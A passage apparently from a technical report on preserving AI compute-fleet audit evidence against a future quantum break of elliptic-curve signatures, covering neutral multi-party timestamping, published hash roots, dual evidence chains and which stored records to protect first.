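| Stamped 2027, renewed 2034 | 2034 | No | Yes |

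A Bulletproof also remains good evidence if the auditor can show that it and its commitments existed before 2033.

### Who should run the timestamp service

A timestamping service run by the owner could backdate records, and one run by a rival could refuse to stamp them. Under a treaty, each side could run its own service and a neutral country could run a third. The owner would send each day's root to all three, and the parties would accept a date that at least two services had signed. Backdating would then require two services to collude, and a single service could not block a record by refusing to sign.

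The parties should also publish the roots. Each week, they would combine the seven daily roots in another hash tree, whose own root, at 64 hexadecimal characters, would fit in a newspaper notice. Five years would take about 260 notices. Libraries in both countries would hold copies, and neither government could easily change them all.

The roots could also be stored on a blockchain, but most blockchains use elliptic-curve signatures themselves. Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates assume that the blockchain will move to quantum-resistant signatures and rules for agreeing on its history before the break date, and that enough new blocks will have been added after the old entry by then. If the blockchain moves too late, the entry might no longer be reliable evidence of age.

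Some archives use a notary, who checks the old evidence, certifies it and then discards it. This keeps the file small, but Geihs notes that later verifiers cannot repeat the notary's checks. Rivals would do better to keep the whole chain, which takes little space.

### If the break is secret

Babbush and colleagues think late entrants might race to build a working quantum computer, perhaps using stolen designs, and that the first sign of one could be thefts on a blockchain. A fleet owner with such a machine who wanted to rewrite its records would have good reason to avoid these thefts, because they could reveal the machine. If the auditor in 2040 learned that someone had secretly broken the curves in 2029, the 2030 renewal would turn out to have been too late.

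To prepare for this kind of discovery, Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two separate chains of evidence, with different hash functions and timestamp services that use different signature algorithms. One chain might use SHA-256 and LMS, and the other SHA-3 and ML-DSA. Neither would depend on an elliptic curve, so a secret break of elliptic-curve signatures in 2029 would leave both intact.

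The record's own signatures and commitments would still be vulnerable from 2029 onwards. Frequent timestamps help because a court can choose a cut-off date long after the event. Suppose the example fleet starts up in January 2030 and a court later concludes that the curves broke on 1 July 2032. Daily timestamps would preserve the first 30 months of the record, half the total, while one timestamp at the end of each year would preserve only the first 24 months.

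Valsorda reads the NSA's December 2026 advisory to mean that 256-bit curves may already be much weaker than people thought. If that is right, a timestamp obtained today might already be too late for some records, though it would still protect them against anyone who learns to break the curves later.

### Which stored records to treat first

*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) compares three ways to protect AI systems' audit logs, which companies may keep for 10 to 30 years. New records can carry both a classical and a post-quantum signature. A trusted machine can check and re-sign records already in storage, or the archive can put them into a Merkle tree and protect the root.

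The hash tree should come first because it takes little computation. A laptop could hash all 18.25 million records in about a minute, and one timestamp would cover them, so there is no need to choose among them. The tree should include the Bulletproofs, certificates, revocation lists and approved firmware values.

Adding H to old Pedersen commitments takes more organisation because it needs the owner's cooperation. A regulator could order the owner to start with days that might matter in a dispute, such as those in an agreed pause, and with records whose openings the owner plans to destroy. Before the break date, the verifier should ask the owner to open a small random sample to check that the hashes were computed from real openings.

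The verifier should then check the old signatures and proofs before quantum computers can forge them, and have the results timestamped. Kao reports about 250,000 record checks a second on 16 processor cores. At that rate, checking the fleet's archive would take 73 seconds. P-384 signatures are slower to check than the ones Kao used, but even at a hundredth of the speed, the work would take about two hours. Re-signing can record the result, but the archive should keep the original signatures, because a new signature shows only that the re-signer accepted the record.

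A record cannot be fully repaired if the owner has destroyed the opening of a day's commitment. A timestamp can still preserve the accelerator's signature and any Bulletproof that covers that day, but nobody can add a valid H.
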